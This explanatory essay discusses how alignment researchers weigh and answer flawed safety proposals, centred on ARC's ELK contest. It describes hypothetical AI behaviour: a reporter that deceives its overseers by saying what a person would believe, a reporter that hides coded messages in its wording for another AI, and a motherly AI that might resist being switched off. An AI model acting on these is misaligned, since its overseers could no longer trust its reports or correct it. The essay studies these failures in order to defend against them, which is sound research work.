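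Evaluation can be difficult even when people can run tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to write code, argues that verification has become the harder problem. Any test is only a proxy for what the user wants, and training a system to pass the test widens the gap between the two. Wei's Instagram example seems more convincing if "works" means the pages load than if it means the code is secure.

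### Comparing like with like

Leike claims that a good idea is harder to produce than to recognise, while the experts who complain about flawed proposals claim that a bad idea is easier to produce than to refute. Both claims can be true because they are mostly about different things. Suppose it takes ten years to find a sound scheme and one year to confirm that it is sound. It could still take three hours to refute a flawed scheme that somebody wrote in ten minutes.

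| Comparison | Who makes it | Which probably takes more work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a sound scheme, or confirming that it is sound | Leike and Christiano say that finding it is harder; Wentworth and Dai doubt that people can confirm it reliably | Finding it, though nobody has yet done either for superintelligent systems |
| Writing a flawed scheme, or spotting its flaw | Temple says that criticism is easier than creation | Writing it, if the flaw is familiar; possibly spotting the flaw, if the scheme is elaborate or someone has optimised it to mislead |
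| Spotting a flaw, or convincing others of it | Experts who complain about long arguments say that convincing is harder; Christiano says that people can easily verify a flaw in software once someone points it out | Convincing others, if they lack the background and nobody can run a test |

A scheme is much easier to reject than to confirm, because an expert can reject it by finding one situation in which it goes wrong, but can confirm it only by ruling out every such situation. The same expert might reject the off switch in ten seconds and be unable to say after a year whether a sophisticated scheme is safe. Temple's argument is therefore useful to a grant reviewer with a pile of weak applications, but of little help to someone deciding whether to switch on a superintelligent system.

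The third comparison matters most for the experts' complaint, because it covers the explaining and persuading. Christiano's evidence comes from software. He looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks innocent but does something harmful, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. If people don't believe that a program has a security hole, whoever found it can show them by attacking the program. Wentworth's counterexample was jury trials. He thinks juries are so unreliable that jurors must sometimes fail to see a flaw in one lawyer's argument even after the other lawyer has explained it. Another commenter replied that jurors may misunderstand the rules, or ignore them.

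Alignment schemes for superintelligent systems seem more like jury trials than software in this respect, because nobody can safely demonstrate a failure. Christiano suggested studying the question by looking for flaws that take people an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise after someone has pointed them out. Nobody seems to have done this for alignment proposals. The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky might be one such case, since Hibbard still rejected the objection three years after he first heard it, but Yudkowsky's argument could also have had a gap.

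## How often do different people submit the same flawed idea?

An expert can refute a thousand proposals with much less work if they are all versions of the same ten ideas. The best evidence on how much proposals overlap comes from a contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation founded by Paul Christiano, ran in early 2022. ARC received 197 proposals for solving a single problem and later sorted most of them by their flaws.

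### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explained the problem with a story about an AI that guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. The AI then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video could look good even if the actions replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera.

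If the predictor can forecast the misleading video, its internal state must reflect the tampering. So the developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads that state and answers questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?" Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the reporter to answer truthfully even when people can't check.

The obvious method is to train it on easy cases, where people know what happened, and hope that it stays truthful in hard ones. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on the easy cases:

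- **The direct translator** finds what the predictor internally represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The two agree whenever the person is right, so they have the same loss. They disagree only when the video fools people, which is when the developers most need the truth. If the people who label the easy cases make a mistake, the human simulator does better in training, because it copies the mistake.

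ARC works on this problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the strategy would produce a bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues want a strategy that works in the worst case, because one that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards and leave no time to find another. Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, gives a second reason in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). Researchers can reject an idea as soon as they think of any way for it to fail, so they get through many ideas quickly.

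A proposal that counts as flawed in this game might therefore work on real systems. ARC's counterexamples show that a strategy isn't guaranteed to succeed, which is a much weaker verdict than the one AISafety.info gives on the goal of minimising cancer cases.

### 197 proposals

Under the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), a proposal could win a prize without solving the problem, but it had to survive every counterexample ARC had listed so far. When ARC received several similar proposals, it could post a counterexample in the comments, and later entries had to survive that one too. ARC lists nine features that make a case hard. The one that defeats the most proposals is that predicting what a person would believe might be far simpler and quicker than translating what the predictor represents. If training favours simple, fast reporters, it then favours the human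 simulator, which is the reporter that predicts what a person would believe.

Most submissions to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) ELK contest explored approaches ARC had already thought of, according to its *ELK prize results* (2022). ARC found some tricks and counterexamples that were new to it, but said it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be". It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 it had offered for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

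The results describe families of proposals under sixteen headings, covering about 90 per cent of the submissions. That is roughly 177 proposals, an average of eleven per heading. The families are organised by counterexample, so two proposals in the same family share a flaw but may have little else in common. ARC didn't publish the number in each family, and many entries combined several approaches.

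The names listed in the results give a better idea of the overlap. ARC credited people or teams 29 times across six of the strategies, counting Karnofsky twice. Sixteen of those credits are for one strategy, training a reporter that is useful to another AI. Several DeepMind researchers were among the people who had this idea, so they were not all beginners.

### Rewarding answers that vary

The idea of a reporter that is useful to another AI makes more sense as a repair to a simpler idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Suppose the camera shows the same video in two worlds, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, because a person would see the same thing. The direct translator says the diamond is safe only in the first. Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding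 variation, for example by favoring answers that are hard to predict or that respond to changes in the predictor's internal state.

A reporter can get this reward by giving some answers at random. Suppose a person who watched the video would think there was a 95 per cent chance that the diamond was safe. The reporter can use the digits of the predictor's internal state as random numbers and answer "stolen" in 5 per cent of such cases. Its answers then vary with the internal state but have nothing to do with whether anyone took the diamond. On the easy training cases the person is certain, so the randomness has no effect and the reporter answers correctly. If the human simulator is much simpler than the direct translator, it remains simpler with the randomness added. ARC had listed this counterexample before the contest, so it gave the best of these proposals only honourable mentions.

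Random answers are useless to anyone who relies on them. The popular proposal therefore gives the reporter's answers to a second AI with its own task, usually guessing the predictor's internal state, and rewards the reporter if the answers help.

But a reporter can help the second AI by hiding messages in its wording. If it can phrase each answer in eight ways that mean the same thing, its choice of phrasing carries three bits, so a hundred answers carry 300 bits. The two AIs can use these bits as a code even though the answers are false. ARC thought a reporter could essentially always do this, and gave only honourable mentions to entries that failed this way.

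Other entrants anticipated the problem, so they stripped out the phrasing or allowed only a few possible answers, and required the answers to be consistent. To defeat these versions, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its message in a consistent but false story, using details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. An entrant can rule out questions about the moon, but whenever someone may have tampered with the camera, the video leaves many relevant facts unsettled too. ARC considered the reporter's ability to hide a message this way a substantial extra assumption, so these proposals won prizes.

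ARC therefore had to read each version closely enough to see which counterexample applied, and couldn't send all sixteen credited people the same one-line reply. This is the patching problem from Hibbard's dispute with Yudkowsky, except that ARC paid people for good patches.

### Requiring answers to change gradually

ARC credited only Sam Marks with the next strategy. He won $20,000 in the first round of judging, the largest prize anyone received.

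Suppose a thief blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond in its place. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and half as long on each attempt as on the one before. By the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second, which is fast enough to fit between two frames of the video. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, since nearly the same thing happened in both. A human simulator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine, because a person would see the screen going up, but that it is safe in the tenth.

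This suggests penalising sudden jumps in the reporter's answers. The loss goes up if the reporter's answers are far apart for two internal states of the predictor that are very close together. In the example, the human simulator would incur this penalty between the ninth and tenth attempts, but the direct translator wouldn't.

The strategy assumes that similar internal states represent similar situations. But a predictor might store its information as a list of sentences. "The diamond is in the room" and "the diamond is not in the room" differ by one word, so the two states are close, but a truthful reporter has to give opposite answers. The strategy then penalizes the direct translator, and may well penalize a human simulator less.

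A defender could ask the developers to train a predictor whose internal states do change smoothly with the world. ARC replied that nobody knows whether such a representation always exists, and that the world doesn't always change smoothly. When a ball is rolling towards the top of a hill, a tiny increase in speed can decide whether it goes over or rolls back, and a few seconds later it is in a completely different place. ARC allowed that somebody might find a definition of continuity that avoids these problems, but it hadn't found or seen one.

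Marks's proposal takes a few sentences to state and a few paragraphs to answer. It also contains a real observation about how the two reporters differ, which readers could easily miss if ARC had recorded only that the proposal failed.

### Why the entries were so similar

The entrants all started from the same long report, which worked through a series of strategies and their counterexamples. ARC also told them that better training data probably wouldn't be enough, and that they would probably need to "open up the black box" and make the loss depend on the model's internal structure. It said it would hold other approaches to a higher bar. People given the same material and advice will often have the same ideas, so the entries probably overlapped more than proposals from strangers working separately would have.

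Some people who submit proposals also read each other's ideas. David Dalrymple won $5,000 in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s ELK contest for a proposal he had made before the contest. In a comment on ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022), he estimated that he would have been half as likely to think of it without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the money.

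At least one of the contest's ideas has come up again since. Several entrants proposed training a model on a series of human judgements, each more careful than the last, in the hope that it would extend the series beyond the judgements developers can collect and reach the truth. ARC objected that the model might instead learn to imitate a judge who is more careful than any in the data but whom clever tampering can still fool. Labelling each judgement with its position in the series might not help, because the simplest way to fit the labelled data may be to model how the data arose, and such a model could behave badly when given a position that the data never contained.

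In August 2026, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* described a similar method for language models. Developers train the model with oversight that ranges from poor to good, so that in use it will act as if an ideal evaluator were watching. ARC's objection seems to apply to this method too, but only as a possible failure. Researchers can now test whether that failure occurs in real models, which nobody in ARC's game had to do.

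Researchers have also proved that a large class of ELK proposals, those that train a system only by giving feedback on its behaviour, can't guarantee an honest system (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*). Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A system that says what is true and a system that says what the evaluator will believe would then give the same answers throughout training. Both would perform perfectly, so a method that doesn't favour either one may produce either. In the researchers' example, a system learns from an engineer's verdicts whether code is correct. It might learn to recognise correct code or code that the engineer would pass, and nobody can tell which until it sees a bug too subtle for the engineer.

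Anyone can use the theorem to answer a new proposal of this kind, but only if the proposer claims certainty, because the theorem doesn't give a probability of failure. It also doesn't cover proposals that involve inspecting the model's internals, which include most of the prize-winning strategies. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, whereas ARC's counterexamples depend on the two dividing it differently.

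### Two other contests

Before ARC's contest, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised a similar one, the AI Alignment Prize, with Christiano's money. It accepted work on any aspect of alignment. In *Announcement*, the three raised the prize money from the planned $5,000 to $15,000 because the first round had drawn so much good work. Entries fell from 40 in the first round to 10 in the fourth, according to LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post.

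The AI Alignment Awards, whose results came out in 2023, asked for work on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. It received 118 submissions and gave seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000.

| Contest | Entries | Prizes | Share of entries that won a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
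| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | 37 | 5 | 14% |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| ELK contest | 197 | 32 | 16% |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7 | 6% |

These shares don't measure how many entries were flawed, because each contest paid for something different. ARC gave prizes to proposals it could break, as long as breaking them took a new counterexample. Wentworth, one of the judges for the AI Alignment Awards, wrote that Thane Ruthenis's proposal "isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes". Ruthenis still won $11,000 for showing an unusually good understanding of part of the problem. Neither of these other contests published a breakdown of its entries by idea, so we can't use them to confirm how much proposals overlap.

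One of the winning entries does make other people's proposals easier to check, however. Researchers have often suggested making an AI indifferent to whether anyone shuts it down. Maximilian Snyder proved that such an AI can't satisfy two reasonable-looking rules at once. By the first rule, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, it prefers the one with the higher expected score. By the second, it prefers one action to another if the first scores higher when a shutdown happens and also when it doesn't. Four actions with invented scores show the conflict:

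| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

The first rule makes the AI prefer A to B and C to D. The second makes it prefer B to C and D to A, so its preferences form a cycle. Nate Soares, another judge, expected the result to be useful for analysing proposals, since a critic can ask which of the two rules a new scheme gives up and why.

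### Newcomers' first ideas

Contest entrants had usually read something about the problem before entering. The main evidence about people who haven't is Wentworth's 2022 essay on newcomers' bad ideas, which he labels highly subjective and tentative. Wentworth guesses that about 75 per cent of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. The helper might interpret another AI's internals, point out problems in its plans, or assist with research. People who know less about the standard arguments tend to suggest training on human feedback, or iterating until the problems go away. People with a background in theory often reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want by watching what they do, and Wentworth's own first bad idea was a variant of this.

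These ideas overlap with AISafety.info's list of common suggestions, which includes trial and error and using a more powerful AI to control a dangerous one. But nobody appears to have recorded and counted a sample of newcomers' first ideas, so the 75 per cent figure is one mentor's impression.

Wentworth argued against funding nearly everyone who wants to try alignment research. Venture capitalists can back many start-ups without knowing which will succeed, because the start-ups fail for different reasons. If most newcomers begin with the same few ideas, a funder who backs a hundred of them has made only a few separate bets. Wentworth estimates that people take about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work, and he wants funders to pay for that education directly. One commenter pointed out that people paid to do research full-time would probably learn faster, which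 is a reason to fund them even if their first ideas are bad.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought the most common suggestion, "train an AI to help", was a reasonable direction. In his view, newcomers' mistake was to offer it as a solution when it is a whole field of research. Leike's plan for an AI that does alignment research was a version of this suggestion. So some of the repetition that tires experts may come from many people independently having the same sensible idea.

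The statistician Radford Neal had a different worry, that an expert who has rejected an idea fifty times has a standard reason for doing so, and that reason might be wrong. A newcomer who hears "no, that won't work" from a mentor may drop the idea before finding the mistake in that reason. Wentworth answered that he gives the people he mentors very little feedback on their ideas, because he doesn't want them to defer to him. Instead, he has them play ARC's game of builder and breaker and look for holes in their own plans. This also saves the mentor time, since the newcomer looks for the flaws. He thought a summer programme that included such exercises had saved the typical participant about three years.

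### Who spent the hours?

None of the three contests published how many hours its judges worked, but ARC's dates and staff size give a rough upper limit for its contest. According to Karnofsky, ARC had two researchers when the contest opened in the first week of January 2022, and it published the results on 9 March. If both had worked forty-hour weeks on nothing else, they would have had about 720 hours, or 3.7 hours for each of the 197 proposals. They presumably had other work, so the average was probably well below that unless someone helped them.

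ARC reduced its work by explaining the standard counterexamples once, in a report. Ajeya Cotra, one of its three authors, logged about 100 hours on it. ARC could then expect entrants to know those counterexamples and check their own proposals against them. Anyone who sent in a rough outline could expect a reply of a sentence or so, such as "This definitely doesn't qualify." ARC acknowledged that its judging involved fuzzy calls and slightly inconsistent standards, and said that it didn't have time to correct its mistakes.

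The AI Alignment Awards saved its senior judges' time in another way, by having four other judges review the entries before three senior researchers saw them. Grant-makers can be even more selective. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project. It turned down about seven in eight before asking for details, invited the other 101 applicants to submit a full application, and eventually funded 60.

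In the fourth round's *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev said they were ending the AI Alignment Prize because participation had been slowing down. One of them added in the comments that it wasn't fun to run a project that didn't grow. They also doubted that more money would fix the shortage of entries, and one of them thought ten times as much would "mostly attract bad entries". Judges' time may also have contributed, since LessWrong lists the demands on the organisers as a bottleneck, along with a lack of prestige.

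Good entries took a lot of work. One winner of the AI Alignment Prize had the core idea within an hour of reading about the problem, then spent five to ten hours a week on it, on and off, for a few months. Karnofsky spent an estimated 20 to 30 hours on his ELK proposals, including the time he needed to understand the report. That is at least five times as long as ARC could have spent on the average entry. ARC would have paid him $15,000 for the proposals if he hadn't been on its board.

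Over a quarter of the ELK entries earned some money, so they were probably much better than the unsolicited proposals that experts receive. Entrants hoped to be paid and had to get through a report that Karnofsky called extremely dense. He warned that most people would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules.

Some people didn't submit ideas that had come to them quickly. A machine-learning engineer came up with two strategies while spending two hours on the report and related posts. They came so easily that the engineer thought they probably rested on a misunderstanding, and held them back to avoid wasting ARC's time. ARC, which was running the contest mainly to find people to hire, worried instead that good candidates were ruling themselves out.

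## When may an expert leave a proposal unanswered?

ARC had invited proposals and promised to judge them, but most researchers have made no such promise to the strangers who send them plans. They can write a full reply, skim the plan or delete it unread. How much they lose by staying silent depends on how often such plans contain something good.

### Arbital's advice to newcomers

In *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, a page of advice he wrote for Arbital, Yudkowsky argues for leaving proposals unanswered. He addresses people who think that one idea solves everything, whether it is a simple goal for the AI, a guideline for everyone to follow, or "a large diagram full of boxes with lines to other boxes". He admits that he can't say what is wrong with an idea he hasn't seen, but he expects it to fail. He says researchers have already heard a dozen or so such ideas and probably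 didn't enjoy discussing them, so they have little attention left for the next one.

He also tells newcomers not to assume that researchers who ignore them are hostile to outsiders. Experts in any field, he says, rarely make time for someone who shows no awareness of the usual obstacles. He concedes that everyone in alignment might be missing something simple, but jokes that the problem must be very hard, since so many people solve it in the first 15 seconds. He quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who advised people to discuss a problem thoroughly before proposing answers and observed that they are more likely to skip this step when the problem is difficult.

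A newcomer who wants experts to consider a proposal should first look up why people think alignment is hard and what questions a new approach will face. Yudkowsky suggests that the newcomer then work on one subproblem and contribute something non-obvious about it. Someone with a broad new approach could show exactly how it solves one such subproblem. The idea should also be precise enough to refute.

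These conditions transfer work from the expert to the newcomer, because someone who already knows the standard difficulties needs a much shorter explanation.

Yudkowsky also suggests looking for a flaw in somebody else's proposal. Most proposals fail, so a critic who starts by assuming that one is broken or incomplete is more likely to be right than an inventor who thinks they have solved everything.

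### Christiano's objection

In a 2016 comment under the page, Christiano wrote that he also worried newcomers would redo existing work, but thought the page risked seeming condescending. He wrote that it might suit a random person discussing alignment on LessWrong, but not a machine-learning researcher new to the subject, even one with incorrect ideas. He thought that mainstream researchers knew much more about doing good research than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, and that each side ignored the other in response to being ignored.

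His more serious objection was to the advice about subproblems, because somebody has to decide how to divide the problem up. He imagined a community that thinks of AI safety as a list of things a robot might do, such as injuring people, offending them or stealing. A visitor says they really need a better account of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things one could in principle work out by reasoning alone and which MIRI was studying at the time. The visitor explains a long research agenda, but the community can't understand it and suggests starting with a subproblem like preventing robots from injuring people.

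Christiano admitted that the comparison was unfair, but he thought his own approach could get the same reception. He was working on "act-based" agents, which choose each action according to what their user would want at the time. People can work on parts of this approach separately, but MIRI divided the problem into different parts. An expert who applied Yudkowsky's rule strictly might dismiss it as another attempt to solve everything at once.

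Yudkowsky agreed that the page was "problematic in present form" and edited some of the language. He said he had been trying too hard to rescue people who think they have solved the whole problem in 15 seconds, which "unfortunately includes a number of prestigious people". He asked what Christiano would do about them instead, or whether everyone should just accept that they will always be around.

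Yudkowsky also said that act-based agents might claim to solve too much with too simple an idea. But Christiano hadn't left the idea too vague to criticise and, as far as Yudkowsky knew, hadn't come up with it in 15 seconds. Yudkowsky was happy for people to build a large theory if they defended it in detail. In practice, he seems to have cared more about precision and effort than about whether someone had picked an approved subproblem. Precision is also the condition that Christiano's objection weakens least, because people can state an idea precisely however they divide up the problem. The expert may still have to learn unfamiliar terms to follow it.

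Christiano also asked which proposals newcomers were supposed to find holes in. He thought that MIRI's results were only indirectly connected to safety, and that someone who wanted to control AI would gain little from criticising a theorem about logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky suggested utility indifference, the idea about shutdown that Snyder's prize-winning proof later addressed.

### Looking for flaws in your own plan

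In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky complains that people see it as their job to propose solutions and somebody else's job to prove them wrong. He wants the people with plans to take responsibility for finding the flaws. He also says that many naive proposals come from people who never described concretely what training they would do or what output it was meant to align. A newcomer can at least give that description, and it might take only an afternoon to write down what the system would learn from and what would raise or lower its loss.

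Finding a flaw in your own plan is hard. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier observed that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best in the field, can create a cipher that they can't break themselves. His *Schneier's Law* traces the idea back at least to Charles Babbage, who wrote in 1864 about how strongly people believe in the ciphers they invent. If the same is true of alignment, a newcomer who searches their own plan for a week and finds no flaw has learned very little about whether it works.

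A newcomer can only partly do what Yudkowsky asks. They can check a plan against failures other people have described, but they will probably miss a new kind of failure until they have had practice. Wentworth's builder-and-breaker exercises are one way to practise. Experts also miss flaws in their own work, so a senior researcher who demands that newcomers find every hole first is asking for something nobody can do alone.

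### Schneier's advice to cipher designers

Cryptographers have a similar problem with proposals from strangers. In "Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer", published in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) wrote that he was seeing about two new amateur ciphers a week and that very few were likely to be secure. He explained that cryptographers don't have time to break them all, so they look at ciphers that are interesting or that will give them something to publish. They choose ciphers that are designed by respected cryptographers, appear in the academic literature, or are used in large public systems such as mobile phones. A design posted to a newsgroup by an unknown person "won't get a second glance".

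Several of Schneier's conditions for considering a proposal resemble Yudkowsky's. The designer should use standard notation, compare the cipher with earlier ones, and show why it resists each major known attack. He expected the last task to take months. He also wanted the designer to explain the cipher's advantage over existing ones, since nobody needs another cipher that is merely secure.

Schneier's main advice to beginners was to start by breaking other people's ciphers. They should practise on ciphers that have already been broken, without looking at the answers, then break an unbroken one and publish the result. Most conferences turned down designs from unknown people but accepted papers that broke existing ciphers. Schneier's own team spent over 1,000 hours analysing their cipher Twofish, including breaking simplified versions of it. He said anyone could have designed something like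 Twofish, and he thought its strength came from that analysis.

This filter takes experts almost no time or effort per cipher, because they assess the designer instead of the cipher. It works well in cryptography because other people can check that an attack succeeds. Critics of plans for superintelligent systems can't demonstrate flaws in a comparable way, so newcomers to alignment have a harder time building a reputation by finding them.

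Schneier also tells of an amateur who kept bringing a cipher to one of Schneier's friends. The friend would break it, the amateur would fix it, and the friend would break it again. Eventually the friend laid out three envelopes, each containing an attack. He told the amateur to take one and not to come back until he had discovered the other two, and the amateur never came back.

An alignment researcher could answer patches the same way, by explaining one flaw and saying there are two more. The researcher first has to find all three, but that may take much less time than explaining them. The proposer then has to do the next round of work. But the method discourages people, and nothing in the story suggests that the amateur learned anything.

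### The danger of answering every patch

Answering patch after patch can do harm as well as take up time. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes a client with no training in cryptography who wanted to design his own cipher. Schneier's company broke the first version in a day and the second in two. It also broke the third, but the fourth survived the 40 hours of analysis that the client had paid for.

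Schneier thought the client, though happy, was in one way worse off than before. Any competent cryptographer could have seen that the first version was flawed. The fourth version had no obvious flaw and came with a written analysis showing that experts had failed to break it in 40 hours. Someone who looked at it for a few days would probably find nothing, yet it could still be insecure.

The same could happen with an alignment proposal. Each patch removes a flaw the expert could find, so the proposer can end up with a plan whose remaining flaws are ones the expert can't find. The proposer can also truthfully say that a well-known researcher ran out of objections.

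Schneier didn't think people should stop breaking and fixing things, since most good cryptographic systems got good that way. Designers developed IPsec, a standard for securing internet traffic, by proposing, breaking and modifying versions of it. But they did this in public, and many people put a lot of effort into it. An expert who answers patches by private email is in much the same position as Schneier's company with its 40 hours. If the expert is going to do several rounds, it seems better to do them where others can join in.

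### Landau's cards

Mathematicians had to find a way to deal with strangers' proofs long before this. In 1908 the Göttingen Academy of Sciences announced a prize of 100,000 marks, left by Paul Wolfskehl in his will, for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. The prize would be worth about a million pounds today, and according to MacTutor's *27th June*, people submitted thousands of attempts.

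Edmund Landau, who headed the mathematics department at Göttingen from 1909 to 1934, had to examine the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem that people submitted for a prize. Singh (1997), in *Fermat's Last Theorem*, says that dozens of confused proofs arrived each month and kept interrupting Landau's research, while serious mathematicians showed little interest in the prize. So Landau printed hundreds of cards with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and gave each new proof to a student with a card to fill in.

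The student had to find a flaw and say where it was, but didn't have to teach the sender any mathematics or persuade them. Landau could stop at the first mistake because one false step invalidates a proof. The work also went to people who had more time to spare than he did and might learn from it.

With Landau's cards, every sender got a verdict on their own proof and a reason they could look up. Schneier's amateurs got neither until they had established a reputation. But Landau's method took time for each proof, and it worked only if the sender had written one. A student can't fill in a page and line for "just turn the AI off". An alignment researcher could use such cards only for proposals that are precise enough to contain a first mistake and that fail because of something in them rather than something missing.

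### Heegner's proof

In 1952 Kurt Heegner, who never held a university post, published the solution to a problem that went back to Gauss. An ordinary whole number can be split into primes in only one way, so 12 is always 2 × 2 × 3. This can fail in a larger number system. If we include the square root of −5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be split further. Mathematicians knew of nine number systems built from the square root of a negative number in which every number still splits in only one way. Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot had proved in 1934 that there was at most one more, and Heegner proved that there were no others.

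Other mathematicians thought Heegner's proof had a gap. Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, says that Heegner wrote in an "amateurish and rather mystical style", so perhaps unsurprisingly, nobody tried very hard to understand him. He also relied on an old textbook, Heinrich Weber's *Algebra*, whose subject had gone out of fashion. According to Birch, by 1952 nobody still knew the book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done.

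Harold Stark came across Heegner's paper in 1963 while working on his doctorate. In *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, Stark (2007) recalls that people at a conference that year reaffirmed the view that Heegner was wrong. People commonly said that the proof depended on an unproved conjecture of Weber's. Heegner had used the conjecture in unrelated parts of the paper, but this proof didn't need it.

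Bryan Birch first saw Heegner's paper in 1966, the year after Heegner died. He had heard that it was wrong, but as far as he could see, the result followed from Weber's book. To be certain, he had to read Weber, and his German wasn't good. By the end of 1967 he had established that Heegner was right. Stark and Alan Baker had solved the problem themselves by then, and according to Patterson, in *The life of Kurt Heegner*, mathematicians re-examined Heegner's solution only after theirs.

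People dismissed the paper because of one supposed gap, and nobody noticed that its other results, which were clearly correct, held the beginnings of a valuable new method. Birch developed Heegner points from that work, and number theorists now use them.

Heegner would have done badly on Schneier's conditions because he wrote eccentrically. He knew the relevant literature, as Yudkowsky advises, but his readers didn't, so they couldn't tell that he did. Landau's cards might have served him better. A student who had to name the line where the proof used Weber's conjecture wouldn't have found one, but might have marked some other step as the mistake because it was too hard to follow. The case also supports Radford Neal's worry that experts can keep repeating a standard objection that is wrong.

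Heegner's case is little evidence of how often experts dismiss correct proofs. He is famous because others later found that he was right, and nobody can count the correct papers that remain forgotten. By contrast, thousands of attempted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem failed, and a professional mathematician, Andrew Wiles, eventually solved the problem. Mathematicians could at least settle whether Heegner was right by checking his steps against Weber's book. If alignment researchers wrongly dismiss a plan for controlling superintelligent systems, they may have no equally reliable way to discover their mistake.

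### What is a skim worth?

An expert who won't write a full reply can still skim a proposal. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 contains an idea that would save researchers 500 hours of work. An unread proposal would then save an average of 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5 hours. A 15-minute skim takes half that time, so it is worthwhile if the expert would recognise a good idea. A seven-hour reply takes fourteen times as long as the proposal would save on average. For the reply to save at least as much time as it takes, the chance of a good idea would have to be at least 7 ÷ 500, or about 1 in 71.

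The expert could therefore skim every proposal and spend seven hours on each one that looks promising. Suppose 10,000 proposals arrive over many years and ten are good. If the expert picks out 80 per cent of the good ones and 2 per cent of the bad ones by skimming, 8 good proposals and about 200 bad ones remain. About 1 in 26 of these is good, so each is worth seven hours of study.

| Policy for 10,000 proposals | Hours spent | Hours saved | Net gain |
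|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spend seven hours on each | 70,000 | 5,000 | −65,000 |
| Skim all, then spend seven hours on each of the 208 that look promising | 3,956 | 4,000 | 44 |
| Skim all, if a skim never makes a mistake | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

If the skim is fallible, the policy barely does better than deleting everything. If 5 per cent of the bad proposals passed the skim instead of 2 per cent, the expert would lose about 2,000 hours. If only half of the good ones passed, the hours saved would only equal the hours spent skimming, leaving none for further study.

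An expert who skims is also most likely to miss an idea like Heegner's. A number theorist who spent 15 minutes on his paper in 1960 would have noticed the strange style, remembered hearing about a gap, and stopped reading. Experts recognise a good idea more easily when it resembles what they already believe.

500 hours may be far too low a value for a solution to alignment. If a complete solution would save 1,000 researchers ten years of work each, it would be worth about 20 million hours. A proposal with a one-in-a-million chance of being that solution would then be worth 20 hours, and the expert should write the seven-hour reply. If the chance is one in 100 million, the proposal is worth 12 minutes, which is less time than the skim takes. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart. The expert can more usefully ask whether seven hours on the proposal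 would help more than seven hours of their own research, which also has a small chance of leading to a solution.

A reply can be worthwhile even if the proposal is worthless. A reply that takes seven hours saves as much time as it uses if it spares 28 other experts from skimming the same idea for 15 minutes each. For that to happen, the expert has to publish the reply and the others have to know it exists.

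### Prominent people with simple ideas

In his keynote at the Ai4 conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on AI, suggested giving AI systems maternal instincts so that they care deeply about people (Shibu, 2025). He thought trying to keep machines permanently subservient wouldn't work (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). The only example he could give of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother (Fortune, 2025), and he compared AI systems to the mothers and people to the babies.

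As a complete plan, Hinton's motherly AI has much the same problems as telling an AI to be friendly. It might also resist being switched off, like the parent in AISafety.info's example. Hinton might accept that, since he doesn't expect people to stay in control. He was also asking researchers to work on the idea, and Hubinger said of training an AI to help that a research direction doesn't need to be a finished solution.

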